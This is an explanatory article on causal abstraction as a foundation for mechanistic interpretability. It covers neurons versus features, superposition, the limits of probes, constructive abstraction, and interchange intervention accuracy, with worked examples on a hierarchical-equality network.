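# Causal abstraction and feature-level explanations of neural networks

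## Neurons, features and causal models

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm counts as a faithful, coarser description of a more detailed system. Researchers have used it to analyse weather patterns, human brains and artificial neural networks. For a neural network, the detailed system is the trained network with every number inside it, and the algorithm is something a person could write down in a few lines. The theory belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what networks do by studying their internal workings. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Causal Abstraction* as a common foundation for that field's methods.

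### Activations and the neuron-level account

A neural network is a stack of layers of neurons. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) defines a neuron as a unit that takes in numbers from several other units and outputs a single number. That number is the neuron's activation. In a common simple design, the neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same while the activations change with each input.

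The activations of one layer, written in a row, form a vector. If a layer has two neurons that output 3 and 0.5, its activation vector is (3, 0.5), a point in a plane. A layer with 4,000 neurons gives a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, where the same geometry of directions, distances and angles applies.

Anyone who has a network's weights can compute its output for any input, and can also compute what the output would be if a neuron in the middle had a different activation. The weights therefore provide a complete causal account of the network, but as Geiger and colleagues point out, people can't grasp the principles at work from a list of weights and activations. They compare the situation to studying the weather or an economy, where a great many small quantities interact and people rely on larger ones such as pressure fronts or inflation. Unlike a meteorologist, however, a researcher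 studying a network can measure and change every small quantity exactly.

### Why single neurons are often poor units

The obvious first attempt at a coarser account is to label each neuron, which works only sometimes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers in the mid-2010s inspected text-processing networks by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. A famous example in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A network may also spread one concept over many neurons.

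A made-up layer with two neurons shows how a neuron can respond to more than one property while a single property is spread across several neurons. Suppose that French text adds (1, 1) to the activation vector, and that any mention of a dog adds (1, −1). The first neuron then responds to both French and dogs, and French changes the activations of both neurons. The two properties can still be separated, because half the sum of the activations rises by 1 for French and is unaffected by dogs, while half their difference rises by 1 for dogs and is unaffected by French. The network has stored its concepts along directions that are rotated relative to its neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, stress that such a rotation is enough to make neurons polysemantic.

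If the same layer also has to register mentions of DNA, say by adding (1, 0), a text that mentions only DNA gives a reading of 0.5 for French and 0.5 for dogs. These false readings are called interference, which is unavoidable once a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, a condition known as superposition. A later layer can remove them by treating readings of 0.5 or less as zero. But it cannot distinguish a French text about a dog from a double-strength mention of DNA, because both produce (2, 0). Superposition is therefore useful only when the features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur in any one input.

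In late 2026, researchers began to openly dispute how common all this is in large trained networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the AI company Goodfire, Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence, some of which he had helped find. For instance, the neuron for cats and cars was detecting a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a magazine report on the essay. Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. He called the audits preliminary and said the figure was sensitive to what counts as a single job.

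A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer numbers. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run of another Qwen model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons, and a second model could use these to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They grant that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output rather than what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

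Others were less impressed. Christopher Potts, who wrote *Causal Abstraction* with Geiger, thought Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of leading models is understood. The most useful reply so far is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep the error from rising by more than 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

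The number of neurons matters more here than the dispute over how cleanly each one can be interpreted. Even if all 286,000 neurons had accurate one-line descriptions, the descriptions for a single token would fill a shelf of books and still leave out what the neurons do together.

### What researchers mean by a feature

The word for a better unit is "feature", and the literature uses it loosely. Sometimes it means a property of the input, such as being in French. More often it means a quantity computed from activations that serves as a unit of explanation, and this quantity can take several forms:

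- A neuron. The feature's value is the activation of that one neuron.
- A direction. The value is the position of the activation vector along some line through the space, such as half the sum of the two activations in the French example. A neuron is the special case in which the line is one of the axes.
- A subspace. The value is a position in a plane or some larger flat part of the space, and so consists of several numbers. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature in this purely geometric way and leave it to experiment whether a given subspace means anything.
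- A dictionary entry. Here the feature is one of a long list of directions, and each activation vector is approximately a sum of a few of them. Anthropic's researchers, in the Transformer Circuits Thread, described features as vectors over the neurons, with more vectors in the list than there are neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns such a list.

Most of these uses rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space. For example, the vector for "Paris" might be a sum of directions for France, capital cities and art (*How to track your tangent space*, 2026). *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version is false as it stands, because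 language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions rather than a single direction. The weak version is safe, but Lee and colleagues reasonably complain that it is so loose that hardly anything could refute it.

Its main rival holds that concepts lie on low-dimensional curved surfaces, called manifolds, which the network adds together. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) cites age, temperature and colour as concepts whose activations trace smooth shapes. On this view, distances along the shape carry meaning, as directions do. Cammarata offers another rival view, that the network's own neurons are already the right units, so there is no need to look for other directions.

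Whether a representation looks linear can also depend on which quantity researchers look for. Lee and colleagues describe a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers applied to its activations were only 62 to 75% accurate at identifying whether a square held a black or a white piece. Accuracy reached 99% when researchers later had the classifiers identify whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

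### Causal models and interventions

To say what a feature does, we need a way to describe causes. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, and a rule for each variable that sets its value from the values of others. For example, a model might have two variables, a switch S and a lamp L, each either on or off. The rule for L sets it to the same value as S. S depends on nothing else in the model, so its rule states a fixed value, such as on.

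An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its rule, and leaves all the other rules unchanged. Setting S to off turns L off too, but setting L to off, for example by unscrewing the bulb, leaves S on. These results show that L depends on S, which observation alone could not reveal because the two variables always agree when nobody intervenes.

A neural network is a causal model. Its variables are the neurons, their values are the activations, and the weights define the rules for computing those values. Intervening on the network means overwriting one or more activations partway through a run and computing the later layers from the result. An algorithm can be compared with a network because it is also a causal model, though one with far fewer variables.

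### Probes and the limits of correlation

A probe is a small classifier, often linear, trained to predict some property of the input from a layer's activations. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers between 2016 and 2019 used probes to predict many properties from networks' activations, from syntactic categories to sentence length. A probe's success does not establish that the network itself uses the property.

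A network need not use the information that a probe can decode from its activations. For example, two neurons in a layer might both output 1 when the text is French and 0 otherwise, while the next layer multiplies the first neuron's activation by 3 and the second's by 0. A probe that reads only the second neuron would identify French text with perfect accuracy, but setting that neuron to 0 or 1,000 would not change the network's output.

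Real networks seldom have weights of exactly zero, but similar gaps appear in them. Joshi and colleagues note cases in which a probe is highly accurate but shifting the activations along the probe's direction does not reliably change the model's behaviour. Number representations are a subtler case. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) starts from the earlier finding that language models place numbers on curved manifolds but compare them using straight directions. Much of the visible curve is therefore irrelevant to the comparison, though other computations may depend on it.

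Joshi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that refuses some requests. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer's activations, then refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the layer may not cause it. An earlier layer may encode a different concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer has a causal influence on refusal under the conditions tested. The model may still have other mechanisms of refusal, and this one may behave differently on unfamiliar prompts.

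A high score also doesn't prove that the network has learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects reports in which probes and other methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which researchers using standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper includes causal analyses among the methods that have failed this way, so intervening on a network doesn't rule out the error.

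### A task with a known algorithm

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the theory with a task simple enough to follow by hand, which they call hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and each object is a triangle, a square or a pentagon. A pair matches if its two objects are the same shape. The correct answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False if only one does. For example, the answer is False for (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), because only the first pair matches, and True for (triangle, square, triangle, square), because neither pair matches.

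The natural algorithm has two intermediate variables. B1 is True if the first two objects are equal, and B2 is True if the last two are equal. The output is True if B1 and B2 have the same value. With the four objects as inputs, the causal model has seven variables, and one can intervene on any of them. If all four objects are pentagons, then B1, B2 and the output are all True. Changing the third object to a triangle and the fourth to a square makes B2 and the output False. If an intervention then sets B1 to False while the first two objects remain pentagons, the output returns to True, because it depends on the objects only through B1 and B2.

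Geiger and colleagues built a neural network by hand that does the same task but has no neuron labeled B1. It represents each object with two activations, so it has eight input neurons, and it answers True when a particular one of its two output neurons has the larger activation.

A network might answer all 81 possible inputs correctly without computing B1 and B2. It could count the matching pairs and answer False only when the count is one, or it could store the 81 answers as a table. Both procedures give the same output as the two-variable algorithm on every input, so testing inputs and outputs can't tell the three apart. Their outputs differ only when someone changes an intermediate value.

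## When an algorithm counts as a coarser description of a network

Causal abstraction compares the effects of interventions to distinguish between procedures that give the same answers. An algorithm is a faithful coarser description of a network if intervening on the network and translating the effect into the algorithm's variables gives the same result as making the matching intervention on the algorithm. Most of the theory concerns how to translate the effects and match the interventions.

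### How the theory developed

The idea that a group of small variables can act as one large variable goes back at least to Herbert Simon and Albert Ando in 1961. The current theory grew out of work in the 2010s on causal models for studying brains, blood tests and the weather.

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, asked how to find good coarse variables. They put two detailed states into the same class if bringing about either one has the same effect, and each class becomes one value of a coarse variable. They tested this on a simulated experiment with 100 brain cells. With probability 0.8, a horizontal bar in an image made half of the cells fire in a joint pulse. A vertical bar made the same cells fire in a 30 Hz rhythm with the same probability. The other half did not respond to the images and fired in a separate rhythm half the time. From 10,000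 images and matching recordings, the method recovered a cause with four values (horizontal bar, vertical bar, both, neither) and an effect with four values (pulse, rhythm, both, neither). Clustering the recordings by appearance alone would have split each effect in two, according to whether the irrelevant rhythm was present.

A year later, in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) started from two existing models and asked when both can describe the same system. Their example of a failure is total cholesterol. Doctors once treated it as a cause of heart disease, but trials of diets that raised it gave contradictory results. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it. Two diets can therefore raise the total equally and have opposite effects on the heart, so a diet's effect can't be predicted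 from the total alone. They called a coarse model an exact transformation of a detailed one when this kind of conflict never arises for the interventions under study.

In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), Beckers and Halpern found this too permissive for some purposes and defined a series of stricter relations. In the last of these, constructive abstraction, each coarse variable summarises its own separate group of detailed ones. They already saw a use for such relations in explaining AI, and *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) restated their definitions for neural networks. In a paper finalised in 2025, Geiger and colleagues then extended the theory to quantities spread over shared neurons, which the earlier definitions could not handle.

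### The central condition

Rubenstein and colleagues compared probability distributions. A trained network normally gives the same activations each time it processes the same input, so Geiger and colleagues drop the probabilities and state the condition as one equation:

τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- L is the low-level model, here the network with one variable per neuron. H is the high-level model, the algorithm.
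- i is an intervention on the network, such as fixing two activations at 0, and L_i is the network with that intervention in force. Supplying an input is also an intervention, since it fixes the input neurons.
- Solve gives the value of every variable after the model has run. Solve(L_i) is thus a complete list of activations, from the input neurons to the output.
- τ (tau) translates such a list into a value for each variable of the algorithm.
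- ω (omega) translates interventions. ω(i) is the intervention on the algorithm that matches i, and H_ω(i) is the algorithm with that intervention in force.

The left side is the result of working in the network and translating at the end, while the right side is the result of translating at the start and working in the algorithm. Zennaro (2022), in *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*, describes the whole family of definitions as requiring these two routes to give the same result. H is an exact transformation of L if they do so for every intervention that ω covers.

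τ and ω must meet two further requirements. First, both must be surjective, meaning that they reach everything on the algorithm's side. Every intervention in the algorithm's permitted set then has at least one counterpart in the network, so the algorithm only makes predictions about changes that someone could carry out there. Second, ω must preserve order. If one intervention fixes two neurons, and a larger one fixes the same two at the same values plus two more, then the algorithm's counterpart of the larger intervention must include its counterpart of the smaller one. Rubenstein and colleagues illustrate the ordering with two light bulbs. Someone can remove the first bulb and then the second, and a coarser model of the room should allow the same sequence.

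How strict the equation is depends on which interventions ω covers. If ω covered only the choice of input, and the algorithm H had no variables besides inputs and output, the equation would require only correct outputs, and a lookup table would satisfy it. The equation is stricter when H has intermediate variables and ω must also cover interventions that fix them.

### Alignments and constructive abstraction

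The equation still puts few limits on τ, which could compute the value of a single high-level variable from every neuron in the network at once. An explanation that says where a variable is located needs more structure, and an alignment supplies it. An alignment has two parts:

- A division of the neurons into groups that do not overlap. Each high-level variable gets one non-empty group, and a leftover group, possibly empty, holds the neurons that match nothing in the algorithm.
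- A map for each high-level variable, which turns the activations of its group into a value of that variable. The map may leave some activations without a translation, but each value of the variable must correspond to at least one setting of the group.

An alignment determines both τ and ω. The function τ translates a complete list of activations by applying each of the alignment's maps to its own group. The function ω does the same for the activations that an intervention fixes, provided that it fixes whole groups. An intervention that fixes only some of the neurons in a group has no counterpart in the algorithm. H is a constructive abstraction of L under an alignment if the central equation holds for the resulting τ and ω.

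Beckers and Halpern thought this was the cleanest of their definitions and probably the easiest to use, though they expected some applications to need weaker ones. Their next strongest definition, strong abstraction, requires a counterpart for every possible intervention on the algorithm but doesn't require separate groups. They conjectured that, given some minor technical conditions, any strong abstraction is also constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) presents examples of strong abstractions that aren't constructive, which count against the conjecture if they meet those conditions.

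Other variants relax or tighten the match. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern allowed the two sides of the equation to differ by a measured amount. They proved that, under suitable conditions, an algorithm that only approximately abstracts a system exactly abstracts some similar system. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), Lorenz and Tull define a stricter "mechanism-level" version, in which each of the algorithm's rules must correspond to a piece of the detailed model that does the same job. They also note that the field has no single formalism and no consensus about which definition suits which situation. Work on neural networks has usually started from constructive abstraction.

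### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a network that does the hierarchical equality task with thirteen neurons. Its objects come in two kinds, written 0 and 1, so it has 16 possible inputs instead of 81. The four input neurons are X1 to X4. Call the first hidden layer G1 to G4, the second hidden layer K1 to K4, and the output Y. ReLU is the rule that keeps a number if it is positive and otherwise gives zero. The network computes:

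- G1 = ReLU(X1 − X2), G2 = ReLU(X2 − X1), G3 = ReLU(X3 − X4), G4 = ReLU(X4 − X3)
- K1 = ReLU(G1 + G2 − G3 − G4), K2 = ReLU(G3 + G4 − G1 − G2), K3 = ReLU(G1 + G2), K4 = ReLU(G3 + G4)
- Y = ReLU(K1 + K2 − 0.99 × K3 − 0.99 × K4)

On any input, at most one of G1 and G2 is above zero, and their sum is the difference between the first two objects. Call that sum d1. It is 0 if the objects match and 1 if they don't. G3 and G4 give the difference d2 for the second pair in the same way. In the next layer, K1 + K2 is the gap between d1 and d2, while K3 and K4 simply repeat d1 and d2. Four cases cover everything that can happen:

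| d1 | d2 | K1, K2, K3, K4 | Sum before the last ReLU | Y | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | same |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1.98 | 0 | same |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | different |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | different |

An output of 0 means that both pairs match or both are mismatched, and any positive output means that only one pair matches. If the last two weights were +0.99 instead of -0.99, two mismatched pairs would give an output of 1.98, wrongly indicating a difference.

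With objects coded as 0 and 1, the network could do without K3 and K4, because the gap between d1 and d2 already determines the answer. They become useful when the codes are less regular, such as 0, 1 and 5. The pairs (0, 1) and (0, 5) are then both mismatched, but their differences are 1 and 5, which leaves a gap of 4. Subtracting 0.99 × 6 brings the sum below zero, so the output is again 0. The larger network for triangles, squares and pentagons uses the same method.

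The algorithm has inputs A1 to A4, intermediate variables B1 and B2, and an output C. The alignment matches each input variable to the input neuron with the same number. It matches B1 to the group {G1, G2}, B2 to {G3, G4}, and C to {Y}. The second hidden layer goes into the leftover group. The input maps leave values unchanged. The map for B1 gives True if G1 and G2 are equal and False otherwise, the map for B2 does the same with G3 and G4, and the map for C gives True if Y is at most 0.

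For the input (1, 0, 0, 0), the first pair differs and the second matches, so G1 is 1, the other first-layer activations are 0, and Y is 0.01. In the algorithm, B1 is False, B2 is True and C is False. If we fix G1 and G2 at 0 without changing the input, both differences become 0, and so do the whole second layer and Y. This state translates to A = (1, 0, 0, 0), B1 True, B2 True, C True. The matching intervention on the algorithm fixes B1 at True. B2 is still True because the second pair still matches, so C becomes True. The two results agree on all seven variables, as the equation requires.

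The other cases are easy to check. When the network runs on an input without intervention, G1 and G2 are both 0 exactly when the first pair matches, so their map gives the right value of B1. The same is true for B2. The later layers depend on the first hidden layer's four activations only through d1 and d2, so the table determines C whether these differences come from the input or from an intervention.

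This holds only for activations that some input can produce. No input makes G1 and G2 both positive. If someone fixed both at 5, the map, read literally, would give B1 the value True because they are equal. But d1 would be 10, and with a matching second pair the network would output 0.1, which means "different". Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that constructive abstraction concerns only interventions that set activations to values actual inputs can produce, so the map should not assign B1 a value for (5, 5). Interchange interventions stay within this range automatically because they copy activations from a run on another input.

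### Forgetting, grouping and merging values

Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment breaks down into three operations, and the small network shows all of them at work.

Marginalization removes variables. Without K1 to K4, nine variables remain, and the output Y depends directly on the first hidden layer. Y is the ReLU of the gap between G1 + G2 and G3 + G4, minus 0.99 times the sum of all four. The calculation is the same as before, but the rule for Y now includes the middle stage.

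Variable merge then turns each group into a single variable. G1 and G2 become one variable whose value is a pair of numbers, such as (1, 0), and G3 and G4 become another. Seven variables remain, the same number as in the algorithm. Changing G1 now requires choosing a value for G2 as well, but the merged variable still contains both activations.

Value merge discards the remaining detail, leaving the two-variable algorithm. In each pair, (0, 0) becomes True, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become False. The output 0 becomes True and 0.01 becomes False.

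In a network without loops, forgetting and grouping only rewrite the same calculation, so merging values is the step that tests an alignment. We can treat (1, 0) and (0, 1) as one value only if the rest of the network responds to them in the same way. Here it does, because every neuron in the second hidden layer gives G1 and G2 equal weight. If we cut the connections leading out of G2, (0, 1) would have the same effect as (0, 0), and no rule for C could be right about both cases in which B1 is False. Total cholesterol fails for the same reason. Grouping LDL and HDL into a pair does no harm, but merging all pairs with the same sum gives a dangerous mixture and a healthy one the same value.

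Merging can also improve an explanation. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. Merging the shades into "red" removes a distinction that doesn't affect whether the bird pecks.

The operations also apply beyond small networks. Geiger and colleagues use them on bubble sort, which sorts a list by passing through it repeatedly and swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Forgetting the comparisons within each pass leaves a model of how the list changes from pass to pass. Grouping each position's values across all passes gives one variable per position that holds its whole history, and these variables depend on one another in a loop. Merging each history into the value it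 settles on leaves a model that takes an unsorted list to a sorted one. Each of these models correctly describes the same process, and the choice among them depends on what one wants to know about it.

### Variables that share neurons

The designers of the thirteen-neuron network gave B1 and B2 separate neurons, but training rarely produces this separation. When two variables depend on the same neurons, as French and dogs did in the two-neuron layer of the previous section, no division of the neurons into non-overlapping groups can separate them. Constructive abstraction then fails even if the network computes both variables.

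Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that reports whether two inputs, a and b, are both 1. The model stores a and b in two neurons, U and V, after a rotation of 20 degrees. To two decimal places, U = 0.94a + 0.34b and V = −0.34a + 0.94b. If both inputs are 1, the layer's activations are (1.28, 0.60). To change the stored value of a to 0 and leave b at 1, we have to change both neurons, so that the activations become (0.34, 0.94). If we overwrite only U with 0.34, the activations become (0.34, 0.60), which decodes to roughly a = 0.12 and b = 0.68 instead of the intended a = 0 and b = 1.

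Their remedy is to translate the layer into new variables before forming any groups. They define a translation as an invertible function from one set of variables to another, so each list of activations has exactly one new description, from which the original can be recovered. Rotating the layer of U and V back by 20 degrees gives two new variables that equal a and b, and each can now form its own group. Translation alone does not simplify the model, because it keeps all the detail, but it allows new groupings. The invertible function that researchers apply to a layer for this purpose is called an alignment map.

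Geiger, Harding and Icard combine the two steps by defining a network as implementing an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the network, where the translation comes from a suitable class. They cite earlier experiments on a network trained to do hierarchical equality. Researchers had failed to match B1 and B2 to separate sets of neurons, but found that rotating a hidden layer was enough to reveal the two-variable algorithm.

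Rotations suffice if the linear representation hypothesis holds for the variables in question. Geiger and colleagues didn't want their theory to assume this, so they also allow nonlinear translations. They mention small recurrent networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time and store it in "onion" representations. In these, a vector's direction encodes which symbol occurred and its size encodes the symbol's position, so no rotation can separate the two.

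### What an intervention algebra guarantees

If we change a and leave b alone, the new activation of U depends on what the layer would have computed without the change. This differs from an ordinary intervention, which simply fixes neurons at chosen values. To make the change, we compute the layer as usual, rotate the result, overwrite one coordinate, rotate back, and run the later layers. Geiger and colleagues call any operation that takes a model's existing rules and returns new ones an "interventional".

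The class of interventionals is enormous, and most of them have little in common with setting a variable. One of them reverses whatever a true-or-false variable would have been. Doing that twice restores the original, whereas setting a variable to False twice leaves it False. To exclude such cases, Geiger and colleagues require the operations to form an intervention algebra, which means that they combine in the way ordinary interventions do. Two laws capture this:

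- If two operations target different variables, their order makes no difference.
- If two operations target the same variable, only the later one counts.

An intervention algebra guarantees that we can set each feature without changing the others, that we can set different features in any order, and that a later setting of a feature overrides an earlier one. For example, changing the tens digit of 352 to 9 gives 392. The result depends on the old number, but the operation leaves the other digits alone, and a later change to the tens digit overrides it. The digits therefore work as variables even though the model stores only whole numbers. Operations that come from a translation always obey both laws. Geiger and colleagues define a modular feature as a variable in a set that a translation makes available, where the operations on that set form an intervention algebra. This definition covers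 both single neurons and perpendicular directions, and we need experiments to determine which of them are useful for explaining a given network.

The guarantee concerns control, and it allows some odd descriptions. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that works out whether the first pair matches, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and copies that answer to the output. It never compares the second pair by itself. But the second pair matches exactly when the circuit's two intermediate values agree, so an invertible translation turns the circuit into the familiar algorithm with B1 and B2. Fixing B1 at True requires setting the first intermediate value to True and replacing the rule for the second so that it checks only whether the last two inputs match. These operations are as modular as those on the thirteen-neuron network, but many people would hesitate to say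 that the circuit uses the algorithm, and researchers disagree about which translations to permit.

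## Testing a hypothesis by swapping activations

The thirteen-neuron network is small enough that we can prove by hand that its algorithm is a constructive abstraction of it. Nobody can do that for a language model, so researchers test a proposed algorithm on a sample of interventions. In the usual test, called an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces some of its activations with those it produces on another input, the source. If those activations encode a variable of the algorithm, the network's output should match what the algorithm produces when it runs on the base with that variable set to its value from the source.

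*Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, 2023) contrasts swapping in activations copied from a real run with activation steering, which pushes activations in a direction the researcher chooses.

### The procedure

1. Write the hypothesis as a causal model. For hierarchical equality, this means B1, B2 and the rule that compares them.
2. List rival algorithms that give the same answers, and work out which interventions would make their outputs differ.
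3. Propose an alignment by naming the activations that should encode each variable.
4. Discard the inputs that the network answers wrongly. The algorithm answers them correctly, so the two disagree before anyone intervenes.
5. Choose pairs of base and source inputs, including pairs on which the rivals disagree.
6. For each pair, run the network on the source and record the aligned activations. Then run it on the base, overwrite the same activations with the recorded ones, and let the later layers finish.
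7. Make the matching change in the algorithm, by fixing the variable at its source value and running the rest on the base. Check whether the two outputs agree.
8. Average the results over all pairs.

For the third step, Geiger and colleagues show that researchers need only name the groups of neurons and translate the inputs. A group's activations on an input then stand for the value that the corresponding variable in the algorithm has on that input. In the thirteen-neuron network, G1 = 1 and G2 = 0 stand for "B1 is False" because they occur when the first two objects differ. If the same activations also occurred on an input where B1 is True, the alignment would fail.

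### A swap worked by hand

The base input is (1, 1, 0, 1) and the source input is (1, 0, 0, 0). In the base, only the first pair matches, so the network outputs "different", and G1 to G4 have activations 0, 0, 0, 1. In the source, only the second pair matches, so the output is again "different", and the activations are 1, 0, 0, 0.

We then run the base again with G1 and G2 copied from the source. The first hidden layer becomes 1, 0, 0, 1, so the differences d1 and d2 both equal 1. The second hidden layer becomes 0, 0, 1, 1. The sum before the last ReLU is −1.98, so the output is 0, which means "same".

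In the algorithm, B1 is False on the source. Setting B1 to False in the base, where B2 is also False, makes the two variables equal, so the algorithm also outputs "same". This agreement is good evidence because each input on its own gives "different", so a swap that had no effect, or one that carried over the source's output, would have produced "different" too.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

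Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. For a set P of base and source pairs,

IIA = (1/|P|) × Σ [N_G←s(b) = H_B←s(b)]

- The sum runs over all pairs (b, s) in P, and |P| is the number of pairs.
- N_G←s(b) is the network's output on base b when the neurons in group G have their activations from source s.
- H_B←s(b) is the algorithm's output on b when variable B has its value from s.
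- The square brackets equal 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

IIA is a graded version of constructive abstraction, which either holds or fails. Geiger and colleagues derive IIA from a general recipe for approximate abstraction that leaves three choices: how to score the similarity between the two sides of the central equation, how often to try each intervention, and how to summarise the scores. IIA is the average score over interchange interventions only, where equal outputs score 1 and unequal outputs score 0. If every base is its own source, the swaps change nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

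We can try every swap in the thirteen-neuron network. There are 16 × 16 = 256 pairs for B1, another 256 for B2, and 16³ = 4,096 combinations in which B1 and B2 take their values from two separate sources. The network and the algorithm agree on all of them. Lorenz and Tull use the term "interchange abstraction" for constructive abstraction restricted to the states that such swaps can reach.

IIA compares only outputs, whereas the central equation compares every variable. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) points out that IIA does not measure the algorithm's inner workings. A high score for B1 is therefore evidence about what G1 and G2 encode and how later layers use it, but not about how the network computed B1.

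A low score is harder to interpret, because the algorithm, the alignment, or both could be wrong. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network that performs its task perfectly but fails some swaps. These failures show only that the algorithm does not abstract the network under the alignment tested, and another alignment might work.

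### What a useless swap would score

On the thirteen-neuron network, B1 is True for half of the inputs. The source's B1 therefore differs from the base's in 128 of the 256 pairs, and the correct answer changes in exactly those pairs. In the other 128, the output should stay the same under the algorithm, so a swap that has no effect on the output gets them all right and scores 50%.

This table gives the scores for several choices of what to copy when testing B1:

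| Activations copied | Answer should change (128 pairs) | Answer should stay (128 pairs) | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| G1 to G4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| G1 only | 50% | 87.5% | 68.75% |
| G1 and G2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Copying G1 alone transfers only one of the two kinds of mismatch, because G1 is positive for (1, 0) but not for (0, 1). This swap scores 69%, mostly from pairs in which the answer should stay the same. When the answer should change, it is right only half the time.

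Pairs with no predicted change are weak evidence for an alignment, but they expose a swap that copies too much. Copying the whole first hidden layer always produces the source's answer, which is wrong for half of these pairs. Benchmarks therefore often include pairs with and without a predicted change. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested whether methods could locate a city's country, continent and language separately. Half of the base prompts asked about the attribute under test, and half asked about another attribute. An intervention on a city's continent should change the answer about its continent but not the answer about its language.

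The baseline depends on the inputs. If the objects come in three shapes instead of two kinds, two random objects match only a third of the time. Swapping B1 then changes the correct answer in four ninths of pairs, so a swap that does nothing scores 56%.

The same arithmetic explains some of the baselines for language models. For two-digit addition, one of the tasks in *MIB*, the hypothesis is that a model stores whether to carry a one. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, swapping in the source's value removes the carry, so the algorithm's answer falls from 42 to 32. Half of the sources are random, and about half of those leave the answer unchanged. The remaining sources all change it. A swap that does nothing should therefore score about 25%, and Muratore and Mathis measured 26% when they swapped randomly chosen directions.

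On this task, the benchmark's best overall method averaged 31% across the layers of the language model Gemma-2 2B and 54% across those of Llama-3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma result as chance, which is reasonable given the floor of 26%, and see only faint signs of success in Llama. They suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may encode one in a nonlinear way that their methods could not find.

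### Inputs that separate rival algorithms

A swap can support one algorithm over another only if the two predict different outputs. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* introduces the method with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, and then adds z. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, swapping the intermediate sum should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. This pair illustrates the method but would be a poor choice for an experiment, because if the swapped activations held y + z instead, the output would be 1 + 5 + 6, which is also 12. With (4, 5, 9) as the source, the output would be 12 if the activations held x + y and 15 if they held y + z.

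Mueller and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to test whether a model first stores the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. If every question labelled its options A to D in order, the fourth position would always have the letter D, and swapping activations could not show which one the model had stored. The researchers therefore also used sources with random letters.

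Muratore and Mathis give an example. In the base question, the options have the labels X, C, P and A, and the second one is right. In the source question, the labels are K, B, Q and D, and the fourth one is right. The predictions are as follows:

- If the swapped activations encode the position, the model should answer A, the base's fourth label.
- If they encode the answer letter, it should answer D.
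- If they encode neither, it should still answer C.

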